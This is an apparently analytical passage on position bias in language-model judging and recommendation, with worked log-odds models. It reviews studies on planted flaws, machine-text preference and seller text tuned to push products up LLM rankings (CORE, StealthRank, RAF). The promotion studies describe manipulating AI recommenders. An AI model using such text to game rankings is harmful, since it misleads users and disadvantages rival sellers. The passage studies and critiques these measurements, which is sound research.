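Position effects are largest when the options are close in quality. Shi and colleagues had judges compare answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks, showing each pair in both orders. For each pair of models, they calculated a *quality gap*, the distance between one model's win rate and the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. Judges were generally more consistent when the gap was larger. The length of the answers and prompts made little difference.

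Part of this relationship comes from how the gap is calculated. Shi and colleagues counted a flip as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If a judge is consistent on a fraction c of the pairs, the gap between the win rate and 50% can be at most c/2. For a judge that is consistent on only 40% of pairs, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points, even if one model's answers are far better.

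Other comparisons avoid this problem. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare GPT-3.5 with three other models. In 67.5% of comparisons with Claude-v1, a close rival, its verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The figure was 98.8% for LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed 46% of its verdicts when Vicuna's opponent was ChatGPT, but 5% when it was the weaker Alpaca-13B. However, when ChatGPT was the judge, it changed more than half of its verdicts on Vicuna and Alpaca despite the large gap between them.

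The preference for a slot need not itself grow as the gap shrinks. Take the earlier example of a model that picks the first of two equals 65% of the time, and suppose that slot and quality add on the log-odds scale. The effect of the same preference on a better option depends on how much better it is:

| Quality advantage (log-odds) | Choice share when first | Choice share when second | Difference |
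|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 2 | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

Under this model, position effects should fade gradually as the gap between answers widens. If position were only a default for ties, its effect would vanish as soon as the judge detected any difference. Wang and colleagues grouped answers by the difference in GPT-4's scores and found that many verdicts flipped at differences of up to one point, while verdicts were fairly stable at three or more. That looks more like a gradual decline, although scores are only a rough guide to the differences a judge has detected.

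### A planted flaw in a research proposal

Position effects depend on how clearly the model can tell the options apart, and a real difference can be hard to see. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,858 pairs of research proposals. They reconstructed one proposal in each pair from a published machine-learning paper. The other was a copy with a planted flaw, such as letting a method use test data that should have been held out. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text. Models had to pick the sounder proposal, once with the original first and once with it second. The researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on human experts' review of a sample.

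The study reports two kinds of accuracy. *Per-order accuracy* counts each trial separately, while *both-orders accuracy* gives credit only if the model picks the original both times. A flip earns half credit on the first and none on the second, so

flip rate = 2 × (per-order accuracy − both-orders accuracy).

Claude Opus 5 judged 77.9% of the pairs correctly in both orders. The older Opus 4.6 was right on about 66% in each order but on only 43% in both, because swapping the order changed its choice on 871 of the 1,858 pairs (47%). The swap changed the choices of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14%. These rates are for hard pairs, since the researchers had removed those that several models solved in both orders. Nearly all of the models reasoned before answering, so Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are nearly immune on factual questions does not extend to comparisons like these.

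When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first, so the model had picked the first proposal both times. By chance, the two orders would come up about equally often. Ebadian and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that reading the flawed version first may distort how a model judges the original.

They also checked whether these models were right for the right reason. They took 8,781 cases from 19 models in which a model was right in only one order, and had another model compare its reasoning in that order with a description of the flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered. In another 14.4%, it pointed to the right part of the proposal but gave a different reason. In eight cases, it missed the flaw entirely. Opus 4.6, which flipped most, identified the exact flaw 92% of the time. Two other models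 rechecked 160 of these ratings and mostly agreed.

A model can therefore prefer the first item and give a correct reason in the same answer. The check does not show that the reason produced the choice. A model that leaned towards the first proposal would look for faults in the second, and would probably find the planted one because the two proposals differ so little. When the flawed proposal came first, the same model could excuse the flaw. In one example, a model wrote that leaving failures out of a calculation "raises a red flag" when the original came first, but that leaving them out solved a problem "perfectly" when the original came second.

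Ebadian and colleagues found that position affected models' reasoning and stated confidence even when it did not change their choice. In pairs that a model got right in both orders, several models reasoned for longer and reported lower confidence when the original came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and weak in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini's confidence was uninformative because it was always high. Longer reasoning did not fully account for the lower confidence, since several models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence had not changed. Choice shares do not capture these effects. Two models can choose the same option every time even if position makes the decision harder for one of them, and that model might change its choice if the options were slightly closer.

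Having the model score each proposal on its own avoids order effects, but in this study it lowered accuracy by 4 to 19 points compared with per-order accuracy in direct comparisons. Accuracy fell least for Opus 4.6, as expected if order had been causing many of its errors.

### Near-ties without a correct answer

Questions without a correct answer are mostly near-ties, because if one product were cheaper, better reviewed and otherwise the same, most people would call it the right choice. Experimenters also create near-ties by matching price and rating so that a cue can affect the choice. Zheng and colleagues found a similar divide between types of question, with consistent verdicts in 86% of comparisons on mathematics and coding but only 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. Some questions without a correct answer are not near-ties. A cheap, slow laptop and an expensive, fast one may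 both be reasonable choices, yet a model may strongly prefer one of them whichever slot it is in.

Position effects may not matter when the options are equally good. A user who gets the first of two equal products loses nothing. Some rule has to break the tie, and taking the first is as reasonable as tossing a coin.

That defence holds only if the options are equally good for the user, and they may not be, even when the model can't tell them apart. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, choose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 requests. It chose the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of requests. The preference remained when Seo replaced the letter labels. For one request, a family lunch in Chile, the model always chose the first of three images. People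 had rated how well these images fitted the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83, so the order alone determined which one the user would have received. A larger model from the same family showed almost no position bias.

When two products are truly tied, always choosing the first does not harm the user, though it may harm the seller of the second. It still distorts the measurement, because it can look like an effect of the cue. More trials in the same order would average out the noise from random choices, but not this error.

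## How item order exaggerates a measured effect

Several research groups have tested whether sellers can raise a product in a model's recommendations by changing its description, and some report very large gains. Item order can inflate these gains in three ways. The experiment may choose a target that starts at the bottom of the list. It may tune and test the text in one fixed order. Or the target may change slots at the same time as its text changes. (Order can also hide an effect, especially in choices between two options, as the next section explains.)

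### Starting at the bottom of the list

*Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called CORE, which adds text to a product's listing. They took 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories and collected the top ten results of an Amazon search for each product, always using the tenth result as the target. A model then ranked the ten listings for a customer.

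The reported baseline is 0%, meaning that the target never reached the top five. With the most effective text, it reached the top five in 91.4% of trials and first place in 80.3%. These are averages over four models current in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.

The meaning of the 0% is unclear. Jin and colleagues "use the original ranking as the baseline", and attribute the zero to the models' rankings largely following the order of the search results. The 0% is a finding if the original ranking is what the model produced without the added text, but it is true by definition if the original ranking is the order of the search results, because the tenth of ten results cannot be in the top five.

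The difference could matter a good deal. Suppose a model ignores order and finds all ten products equally good. With no added text, it would put the tenth product in the top five 50% of the time and first 10% of the time. Setting the baseline to zero by definition would count those 50 and 10 percentage points as effects of the text. Subtracting the 10 points for first place would still leave a gain of 70 points, so the text evidently had a large effect on either reading.

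Measuring the baseline avoids the problem. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 15 ways to promote a product, used each of the 729 items in its lists as the target once and found that 9% ranked first before any edit. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of online shopping, went further in its stability checks, remeasuring the ranking both before and after the rewrite each time a setting changed.

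A second experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that a measured baseline near zero is at least possible. They gave three competing kitchen products different kinds of added text and tried all six orders. One text read like a customer review and another like a reasoned argument for the product. The third was a string of meaningless characters, which they placed last in the two orders below. GPT-4o ranked the products first at these rates:

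| Order of the texts | Argument ranked first | Review ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Argument, review, meaningless string | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| Review, argument, meaningless string | 19.5% | 75.0% |

Whichever of the two persuasive texts came first usually won. Log-odds separate the effect of position from the effect of the text. The log-odds of the argument beating the review are ln(64/30) = 0.76 in the first row and ln(19.5/75) = −1.35 in the second. Half the difference between these numbers, 1.05, is the advantage of coming first. Their average, −0.29, is the effect of the text, which favours the review. Position therefore mattered more than three times as much as the choice of text.

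If each step down a list of ten lowered a product's log-odds by 1.05, the tenth product would come first only about once in 20,000 trials. That is a long extrapolation from three products, and a higher position did not help every text. The product with the meaningless string came first in 2.5% to 4% of trials when it was at the top of the list, and in 5.5% to 7.5% when it was lower down.

A model may also have good reason to follow the order of search results, since that order is itself evidence about relevance. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) tested rerankers, systems that reorder the results of a first search. On SciFact, a test set of scientific claims, the first search scored 0.679 on a measure of ranking quality. A reranker called Perplexity v1.2 raised the score to 0.787 when it received the results in their original order, but scored 0.657, slightly worse than the first search,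 when it received them shuffled. A newer version depended less on the order, and its score fell from 0.802 to 0.753 when the results were shuffled.

The tenth product in an Amazon search is likely to be a weaker match than the products above it, as well as badly placed. If researchers always choose it as the target, they can't tell how much of its low starting rank comes from its position and how much from the product itself.

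### One cue in ten slots

A simple model shows what a low starting point does to the numbers. Jin and colleagues illustrate their theory with a list in which each later slot lowers the log of a product's chance of coming first by 0.3. The version here uses the same penalty but makes the chances add up to 100%. Ten products are equally good, and the one in slot k has the weight

w = e^(−0.3(k − 1)).

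The first product has a weight of 1, the second 0.74 and the tenth 0.07. A product's share of choices is its weight divided by the total weight of 3.67, so the first product gets 27.3% of choices and the tenth gets 1.8%.

A cue worth c log-odds multiplies the target's weight by e^c. If the target is in the first slot, a cue worth 1 raises its weight from 1 to 2.72. The other nine products still have a combined weight of 2.67, so the target's share becomes 2.72/(2.72 + 2.67), or 50.5%. In the tenth slot, the same cue raises the target's weight from 0.07 to 0.18 and its share to only 4.8%.

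The model can also produce a full ranking by choosing one product at a time and removing each choice from the list. A rival of weight v comes before a target of weight w with probability v/(v + w), so the target's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities over all nine rivals.

The table compares the weak cue, worth 1, with a strong one, worth 6. The last column averages the results over all ten slots, as an experiment with a balanced order would.

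| | Target in slot 1 | Target in slot 10 | All ten slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share without a cue | 27.3% | 1.8% | 10.0% |
| Share with the weak cue | 50.5% | 4.8% | 21.5% |
| Share with the strong cue | 99.3% | 88.3% | 95.6% |
| Gain from the weak cue | 23 points | 3 points | 11 points |
| Gain from the strong cue | 72 points | 86 points | 86 points |
| Share multiplied by, weak cue | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
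| Share multiplied by, strong cue | 3.6 | 48 | 9.6 |
| Places gained, weak cue | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Places gained, strong cue | 1.9 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The weak cue raises the product's chance of being chosen by far more percentage points in the first slot than in the last, where the product remains too unlikely a choice for the cue to make much difference. The strong cue produces a larger increase in the last slot, because it nearly guarantees the choice from either position and the product starts at 1.8% in the last slot, compared with 27.3% in the first.

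The other two measures show a larger effect in the last slot for both cues. A ratio grows when the starting share is small, so researchers could truthfully report that the strong cue made a product 48 times as likely to be chosen, or 3.6 times, depending only on the product's position. Gains in rank also depend on the starting point. The first product has an expected rank of 2.9 without a cue, so it can gain at most 1.9 places, while the tenth starts at 8.1 and can gain more than seven.

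Testing the strong cue in the last slot gives almost the same gain in percentage points as averaging over all slots, but it inflates the ratio fivefold and the gain in rank by more than half. Whether a low starting point exaggerates an effect therefore depends on the cue's strength and the measure researchers report.

Real models may not penalise each later slot by the same amount. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one film at a time through every slot in a list of recommendations, keeping everything else the same. With one reranker, the average rank of films that did not fit the request varied by 3.09 places depending on the slot. These films ranked best when placed between the start and the middle of the list, and worse in the first slot or near the end. With a second reranker, designed to ignore order, the variation was only 0.06 places. The error from keeping an item in a fixed slot can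 therefore differ between models in direction as well as size.

### Why test a product in last place?

Testing products in the last slot is reasonable and realistic if the aim is to measure what an overlooked seller could gain. Sellers whose products a model overlooks are the ones who most want to influence it, while a company that already comes first has little reason to rewrite its listing. Jin and colleagues write about small businesses and independent creators near the bottom of the search results.

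Starting a product in last place can also be a demanding test. In the ten-item model, a product there needs a cue worth about 5.4 log-odds to come first 80% of the time. With the same cue, a product in the first slot would come first almost 99% of the time. Text that succeeds from last place is therefore probably strong, and the CORE results are good evidence that added text can overcome a bad position.

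These results support the claim that when the tenth product in a list gains this text and its rivals change nothing, these models usually rank it first. They do not show how much the text would help a typical product. They also do not allow a fair comparison with a cue that another study tested in the middle of a list or in shuffled orders, because the gain in rank depends partly on the starting position.

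The condition that rivals leave their text unchanged also matters. In the three-product experiment, one product had a meaningless string added, one an argument, and one review-style text. With the review-style product listed third, GPT-4o ranked it first in 58% of trials when the string came before the argument, and in 26.5% when the argument came before the string.

### A disputed criticism

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) had already objected to testing products in last place. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, they compared their new promotion method, RAF, with two earlier ones. They write that the original tests of both earlier methods had always put the target at the end of the list, which "may introduce bias and does not reflect realistic scenarios." In their comparison, they shuffled the products and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

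The published descriptions of those earlier tests do not match this criticism. In *StealthRank*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025) did put the target last while developing the text, but say they moved it to a random position for the evaluation. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), discussed below, print an example prompt with the target third and also report tests in random orders. Xing and colleagues may have been describing the released code or an earlier version. A misreading of *StealthRank* seems less likely, since Xiyang Hu co-wrote both that paper and theirs.

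The two papers also report very different results for StealthRank. Both used lists of ten coffee machines from the same collection and the same four models, and both say that they evaluated in random orders. The target's average rank after the edit, where 1 is best, was:

| Model | Tang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 7.34 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.1 | 5.87 |
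| Vicuna-7B | 2.2 | 4.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 5.54 |

If both descriptions of the evaluations are accurate, order cannot explain the gap, even though what Xing and colleagues say about the earlier tests suggests that it could. Another possible explanation is selection. Tang and colleagues generated several candidate texts and kept whichever ranked best, which would make that text look more effective than it is if the reported ranks come from the same trials. Differences in the prompts or tuning could also have contributed.

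Xing and colleagues compare their average ranks with a baseline of 5.5, which they calculated as the average of the ranks from 1 to 10 rather than measured. This baseline is right if each product is the target equally often and the model ranks all ten. But models sometimes recommend only a few products, and researchers may then give the missing ones a rank below the end of the list, which would push the baseline above 5.5. An average rank of 7.34 therefore does not necessarily mean that the text harmed the product.

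### Text tuned to one order

Automated product-promotion methods search for text that raises a product's rank. If the product list stays in the same order throughout the search, the text they find may depend on that order. Ten products can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders, and a test that reuses the original order cannot show whether the text works in any other.

In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) invented ten coffee machines and asked Llama-2, an open model from 2023, to recommend an affordable one. The model almost never recommended the $199 ColdBrew Master, and it usually ranked the $89 QuickBrew Express second. The researchers then tuned text to promote each of these two products separately, keeping the product list in one fixed order. In 200 tests with that same order, each product usually came first when promoted.

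Then they ran 200 trials, each with a new random item order, and ran the model on each order with and without the text. The ColdBrew Master ranked higher with the text in about 40% of trials, the same in about 60%, and almost never lower. For the QuickBrew Express, the text raised and lowered the rank about equally often, so the apparent advantage disappeared.

These counts are hard to compare because the two products had unequal room to move. Without the text, the model almost never listed the ColdBrew Master, so almost any change in its ranking would be a rise. The QuickBrew Express usually started second in the fixed order, so it could rise only one place but fall many. The counts also don't show how far a product moved. A text that raised a product five places in some trials and lowered it one place equally often would appear to have no net benefit.

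Kumar and Lakkaraju next tuned new texts while shuffling the list at every step of the search. In random orders, these texts helped both products much more often than the earlier ones and rarely hurt either product. The fixed-order tests had therefore exaggerated the power of the texts they used, but sellers could still influence this model with texts tuned on shuffled lists.

The same problem can arise with anything else that stays fixed while researchers tune a text. Nimase and colleagues tested this method, RAF and StealthRank with a ranking prompt that none of the three methods had used during tuning. Each target appeared in ten random orders, the same ten before and after the edit. The gains were only 1.3% to 3.1% of the distance from last place to first, or less than a third of a place in a list of ten.

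Nimase and colleagues conclude that order cannot be the reason, because all three methods shuffle the list during tuning. (This is hard to reconcile with the StealthRank paper, which says that the target stayed at the end.) They point to the change of prompt instead. Ordinary rewrites written without access to the ranking model did better, with gains of 7.9% to 12.5% for the six most effective styles. Shuffling the products during tuning may therefore protect against changes in order but not against other changes, such as a different prompt.

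### When the slot changes with the text

In the experiments so far, the researchers kept the target in the same slot with and without the text, or at least intended to. If an edited product also moves up the list, the effect of the text is confounded with the effect of the new slot.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, measured the effects of rewriting a product's description and changing its position separately. Part of their benchmark consists of 500 shopping searches with ten products each. GPT-4o-mini read the ten descriptions and recommended five products, and the researchers recorded the order in which it cited them. In one set of trials, they rewrote a randomly chosen product's description without moving it. In another, they kept the original description and moved the product to a particular position.

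| Change | Average places gained |
|---|---|
| Move to slot 1 | 2.77 |
| Move to slot 2 | 1.78 |
| Move to slot 3 | 0.67 |
| Move to slot 10 | −0.78 |
| Best rewriting method | 0.36 |
| Second-best rewriting method | 0.18 |

The best rewriting method added a summary for language models at the start of the description. It left the product's rank unchanged in 61.0% of cases, raised it in 26.2% and lowered it in 12.8%. Moving the product to the top of the list helped nearly eight times as much on average.

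A small imbalance in the order could therefore pass for a successful rewrite. Suppose that a rewrite has no effect, but that in a fraction f of the trials with the new text the product moves to the first slot. The apparent gain is

2.77 × f.

This equals the best rewriting method's 0.36 places when f is 0.13. If the product's slot is otherwise random, the product would be first in about 22% of the trials with the new text and 10% of those without it. Someone reading a few dozen trials might easily miss the difference.

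An imbalance could also reverse the sign of a result. With Claude Haiku 3.5, every rewriting method made retail products rank slightly lower on average, by 0.29 places for the least harmful method. Moving a product to the first slot raised it by 1.61 places. If the rewritten products were in the first slot in an extra 18% of trials, that would cancel the 0.29-place drop, and any larger imbalance would make the rewrite look beneficial.

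On the live web, a rewrite can itself change a page's position, because a search engine may rank the new version higher. The shop benefits and may not care why, but its gain does not measure how susceptible the model is to the new text.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page in the search results, still matters more than rewriting pages for language models. Their comparison supports this for the rewrites they tested, but it is somewhat uneven because it compares the effect of reaching first place, which may be difficult in a real search, with the effect of trying a rewrite. They also excluded the kind of manipulative text that the other studies tested.

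### The choice of metric

Inflated or conflicting results can also have causes other than order. Puerto and colleagues found that most rewriting methods had almost no effect, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced many of the methods in 2024, had reported considerable improvements. Puerto and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the metric.

The earlier study mainly measured the share of words in a model's answer that discussed the target page, while the later one measured the page's place in the order of citations. These measures can move in opposite directions. If a model still puts a camera fourth but now spends three sentences on its new list of statistics, the camera gains words but stays in the same place. Aggarwal and colleagues also reported a word count that gave more weight to earlier citations. Puerto and colleagues report that scores on that measure generally fell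 after the rewrites, so the two studies agree about which pages the models preferred.

How researchers average their results can matter as much. In *GEO-Bench*, RAF gained 2.6% of the possible distance when each of the five collections of products counted equally. It gained 9.7% when each target counted equally, because more than half of the targets came from the one collection on which it worked well. Nimase and colleagues also found that changing only the evaluation script could change a method's measured gain fivefold. In the ten-item model, using the last slot instead of a balanced order changed the ratio for the strong cue by about as much.

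## How item order hides an effect

Showing the target equally often in each position keeps its position from helping or hurting it on average, but a cue can still look weaker than it is. Suppose the cue is a seller's sentence and the model nearly always picks the first of two products. The sentence can add little when the target is first, because the model would usually pick it anyway, and it rarely changes the choice when the target is second. The average effect across the two orders is then small or zero.

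### Two products and a favoured slot

Suppose a model chooses between two otherwise equal products. A cue adds d to the target's log-odds, and the first slot adds b to the log-odds of whichever product is there. Write σ for the logistic function. The model chooses the target with probability σ(d + b) when it comes first and σ(d − b) when it comes second, so a balanced experiment measures

share = [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] / 2.

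Without a cue, d is zero and the two terms add up to one, so the share is 50% for any b. A slot preference alone therefore cannot create an apparent effect of the cue. The share also keeps the direction of a real effect, because it is above 50% whenever d is positive and below 50% whenever d is negative.

Position bias can shrink the measured effect even when results are averaged over both slots. For a cue with d = 1, the target's share is 73% if b is zero. If b is 2, the share is 95% in the first slot and 27% in the second, which averages 61%. Susceptibility drops from 23 percentage points to 11, although the cue adds the same log-odds in both cases.

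The loss occurs because the logistic function is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. With b = 2 and no cue, the target's share is 88% in the first slot and 12% in the second. The cue adds 7 points in the first slot and 15 in the second, but it would have added 23 to a share of 50%. The weak cue in the earlier ten-item calculation added only three points in the last slot for the same reason.

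| First-slot advantage (b) | First product's share, no cue | Target's share, cue worth 1 | Target's share, cue worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 0.62 | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| 2 | 88% | 61% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 52% | 63% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50.3% | 52% |

For weak cues there is a convenient shortcut. The slope of the logistic function at a share p is p(1 − p), which is one quarter when p is 50%. If the model picks the first of two equal products with probability p, the fraction of a weak cue's effect that survives is therefore about

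4p(1 − p).

If a model picks the first product 65% of the time, 91% of the effect remains, so a mild preference for the first position hides little of the effect. The remaining share falls to 42% when the model picks the first product 88% of the time, and to 12% at 97%.

Slot preference distorts comparisons between models the most. A cue that adds 2 log-odds gets a share of 63% in a model with b = 3, while a cue that adds only 1 gets 73% in a model with no slot preference. The second model looks more susceptible even though the cue's effect on its log-odds is half as large. Comparisons between cues in a single model are safer, since a stronger cue still gets a higher share as long as b stays the same.

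A model can pick the first item about half the time and still have this problem. The formula gives the same share for b = 2 and b = −2, so a model that favours the first slot for some pairs and the second for others can shrink every effect without having an overall lean. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which used the decision model Jev to repeat several political science studies, contains a mild example. In one study, Jev's average lean was only 0.003 on the probability scale, yet swapping the items changed 8.5% of its choices. Only 1.4% of the choices changed when the researchers repeated 493 requests without changing anything.

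The smaller figure, 11 points, correctly describes how much the cue changes the model's choices when the order is balanced, but it understates how much weight the model gives to the cue. Statisticians call a version of this problem *noncollapsibility*. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* gives the example of a drug trial in which treatment raises the chance of an outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women. The odds triple in each group. With three women for every man, the overall chance rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, and the odds multiply by only 2.83.

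In the two-product example, the cue multiplies the target's odds by 2.72 in each slot but by 1.57 in the balanced average. More trials would not close this gap. *Making apples from oranges* notes that such gaps remain even in an ideal randomised trial of any size.

### A preference for machine-written text

Slot preferences have hidden an effect in a real experiment. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models mostly preferred the model-written text. When GPT-4 had written the product descriptions, the models chose its version 89% of the time on average, compared with 36% for human judges.

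The researchers showed every pair in both orders, but warned that this could still mask part of the preference. In their example, a model takes the first item regardless of content 80% of the time, and in the remaining trials picks machine-written text 90% of the time. Its overall share for machine-written text is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%.

This mechanism differs from adding log-odds. If the slot determines the choice in a fixed 80% of trials, no text can raise an item's share above 60%, whereas in the log-odds model a strong enough cue overcomes any slot preference. The headphone trials of Buecheler and colleagues fit the log-odds model better. GPT-4o nearly always chose the first of two identical products, but at equal price it chose the best-seller in all 144 trials, whichever slot it was in.

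*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data of Laurito and colleagues to find out whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour other models' writing over its own. It chose the machine-written product description over the human one in 63% of trials when the machine-written one was its own, and in about 83% when it was another model's.

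Most of that gap came from Llama choosing by slot. It picked the same slot in both orders for 72% of the pairs that included its own text, but for 26% of the others. Same-slot pairs always contribute 50% to the share, so to reach 63% overall, Llama must have chosen its own description in about 96% of the remaining pairs. Among pairs where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own text by two points more than it favoured other models' text.

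The 96% is probably too high for all pairs, because the slot tends to decide the closest comparisons, and leaving them out keeps the clearest preferences. Still, the raw shares would have supported a false conclusion about Llama. Mixtral, another open model, instead had an apparent 12-point preference for its own writing that almost vanished when Żatuchin left out the pairs decided by the slot. Across the 27 sets of comparisons with the necessary records, the slot decided between 8% and 84% of pairs, with a median of 40%.

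### Putting a price on a cue

One way to avoid the shrinkage is to measure the price increase needed to cancel a cue. Buecheler and colleagues start with two matched products, add a cue to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. They call this increase the cue's *price-equivalent*. The best-seller sentence has a price-equivalent of 12.9% for GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones.

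The researchers tested eight price premiums from 0% to 26% on six pairs of headphones and repeated the main experiments on six pairs of coffee machines. For each product pair and premium, they ran 24 trials, six in each of four arrangements that varied which product had the cue and whether the target came first or second. Balancing the cued product as well as the position keeps the appeal of a brand name from being mistaken for an effect of the cue. Testing one cue in one category required 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the whole study required 113,472.

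Those trials cover seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Micro, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers dropped an eighth, Nova Pro, because 21% of its replies contained no usable choice. They ran the full set of cues on GPT-4o and a smaller set on the others, and tested Jev separately with another 49,824 queries.

The two-option model explains why a price helps. Suppose each percentage point of premium takes λ off the target's log-odds. At a premium of g, the target's share is σ(d − λg + b) in the first slot and σ(d − λg − b) in the second. These average 50% only when d − λg is zero, so

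price-equivalent = d / λ.

The slot advantage b drops out. If the influences add in this way, a strong slot preference doesn't change a model's balanced price-equivalent, although it would make the model's choice shares understate the cue's effect.

### Cues that always win

Prices also help distinguish cues so strong that their choice shares reach a ceiling. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the best-selling headphones in 100% of trials and those with a printed serial number in 99%. The two cues are almost equally persuasive by choice share, but the serial number's price-equivalent is 2.0%, less than a sixth of the best-seller's.

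Six of the cue conditions for headphones had shares of at least 95% at equal price. Their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% for "Only a few left in stock" to 21.4% for a claim that the product is the number one best-seller with over 100,000 buyers.

When a model almost always chooses the target, its score barely distinguishes a strong cue from a much stronger one. If it chooses the target in all of 144 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true share starts at about 98%, or 3.9 log-odds. A cue with an effect of 4 log-odds and one with an effect of 10 would both be likely to produce a perfect or nearly perfect score. More trials would raise the lower limit slowly, because near 100%, each additional unit of log-odds makes exceptions almost three times rarer.

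Choice shares can rank two cues in the opposite order from their price-equivalents. At equal price, GPT-4o chose the scarce product in 95% of trials and the one with the "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" wording in 72%, but the cues' price-equivalents are 1.6% and 22.3%, respectively. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that choice share measures how often the model chooses the product with the cue at equal prices, while the price-equivalent measures how much extra cost the cue can offset.

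The second measure, the price-equivalent, however, depends on the model's response to price as well as the cue's pull. Without a cue, GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product fell by about 1.1 for each percentage point added to its price. With the best-seller sentence they fell by about 0.3, and with the "keep" wording by about 0.1. In the formula, some sentences lower λ as well as raise d. The "keep" wording's price-equivalent is therefore large partly because the model responds less to price when that wording is present.

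### A 50% share is not indifference

A *slot-driven model* chooses almost entirely by slot in a given task. If it always takes the first product, the target wins every trial in the first slot and none in the second, so the target's balanced share is 50% regardless of the cue. A model that compared both products carefully and found them equally good would also score 50%.

Llama-3.1-8B came close to this extreme in the headphone experiments, choosing the first product in about 97% of trials. The best-seller sentence gave the target a 55% share, and the claim of 100,000 buyers gave it 57%. Most other cues gave it 50% or 51%.

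These small gains could hide sizeable influences. If the model picks the first of two equal products 97% of the time, b is about 3.5, and a share of 57% implies a cue worth about 1.7 log-odds. The same cue would get a share of 85% in a model with no slot preference. The "keep" wording did clearly move Llama-3.1-8B, with a share of 72%. GPT-4o's share for that wording was also 72%, but a model that picks the first of two equal products 97% of the time would need a cue worth about 3.2 log-odds to reach that share.

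To distinguish indifference from a dominant slot preference, a researcher can make one option worse and see whether the model switches. Buecheler and colleagues did this with two identical products and no cue. At equal price, every model took the first product nearly every time. They then raised the price of the first product until its share fell to half. Here are the results for four models, along with two of the cues at equal price:

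| Model | Premium that cancels the first slot | Target's share, best-seller | Target's share, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 100% | 50% |
| Nova Micro | over 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | over 80% | 55% | 50% |

Both Llama models chose the scarce product 50% of the time, but this result supports different conclusions about them. Llama-3.3-70B switched away from the first product for a small saving, so its preference for that position was weak. A scarcity cue that could not overcome it probably had little influence. Llama-3.1-8B kept choosing the first product even when it cost 80% more, so the cue could have had a substantial influence without changing its choices.

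Nova Micro also stayed with the first product when it cost 80% more, but it chose the best-seller in every trial regardless of slot. It responded to text but barely to price, so a price test alone would have made it look slot-driven. Researchers who suspect that a model is slot-driven should therefore try a strong cue as well as a higher price.

A model's overall rate of choosing the first item can also understate its slot preference. GPT-4o chose the first item close to 100% of the time when the products were identical, but only 56.3% of the time across all cues and prices, and about 65% for cues with price-equivalents below 3%. When a strong cue or a price difference decides the choice and the order is balanced, the chosen product is first in half the trials, which pulls the overall rate towards 50%. Slot preferences likewise shrink the apparent effect of cues.

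A 50% share may still indicate indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model with no preference, when forced to answer "A" or "B", can express indifference by always answering "A". If so, averaging the two orders correctly records the choice as 50–50. The paper reports that models of a language model's preferences fit its choices much better after this averaging.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer some evidence for this view. They had seven open models choose between two investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks, and read the log-odds directly from each model's output scores. In 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models never picked the same slot in both orders. They did so for 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and most often,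 at 42%, for pairs that the researchers had matched to be about equally attractive to the model.

But models can still have a preference when a choice is close. In the matched pairs, their preferences averaged 1.8 log-odds after correction for position, which corresponds to choosing one portfolio 86% of the time. Preferences were presumably weaker in the pairs where models chose by slot, but not necessarily zero. If models chose by slot only when they were indifferent, they should also answer "Equal" when given that option. DeepSeek-V3.1 often chose by slot in the summary comparisons by Zarei and colleagues, but it almost never answered "Equal".

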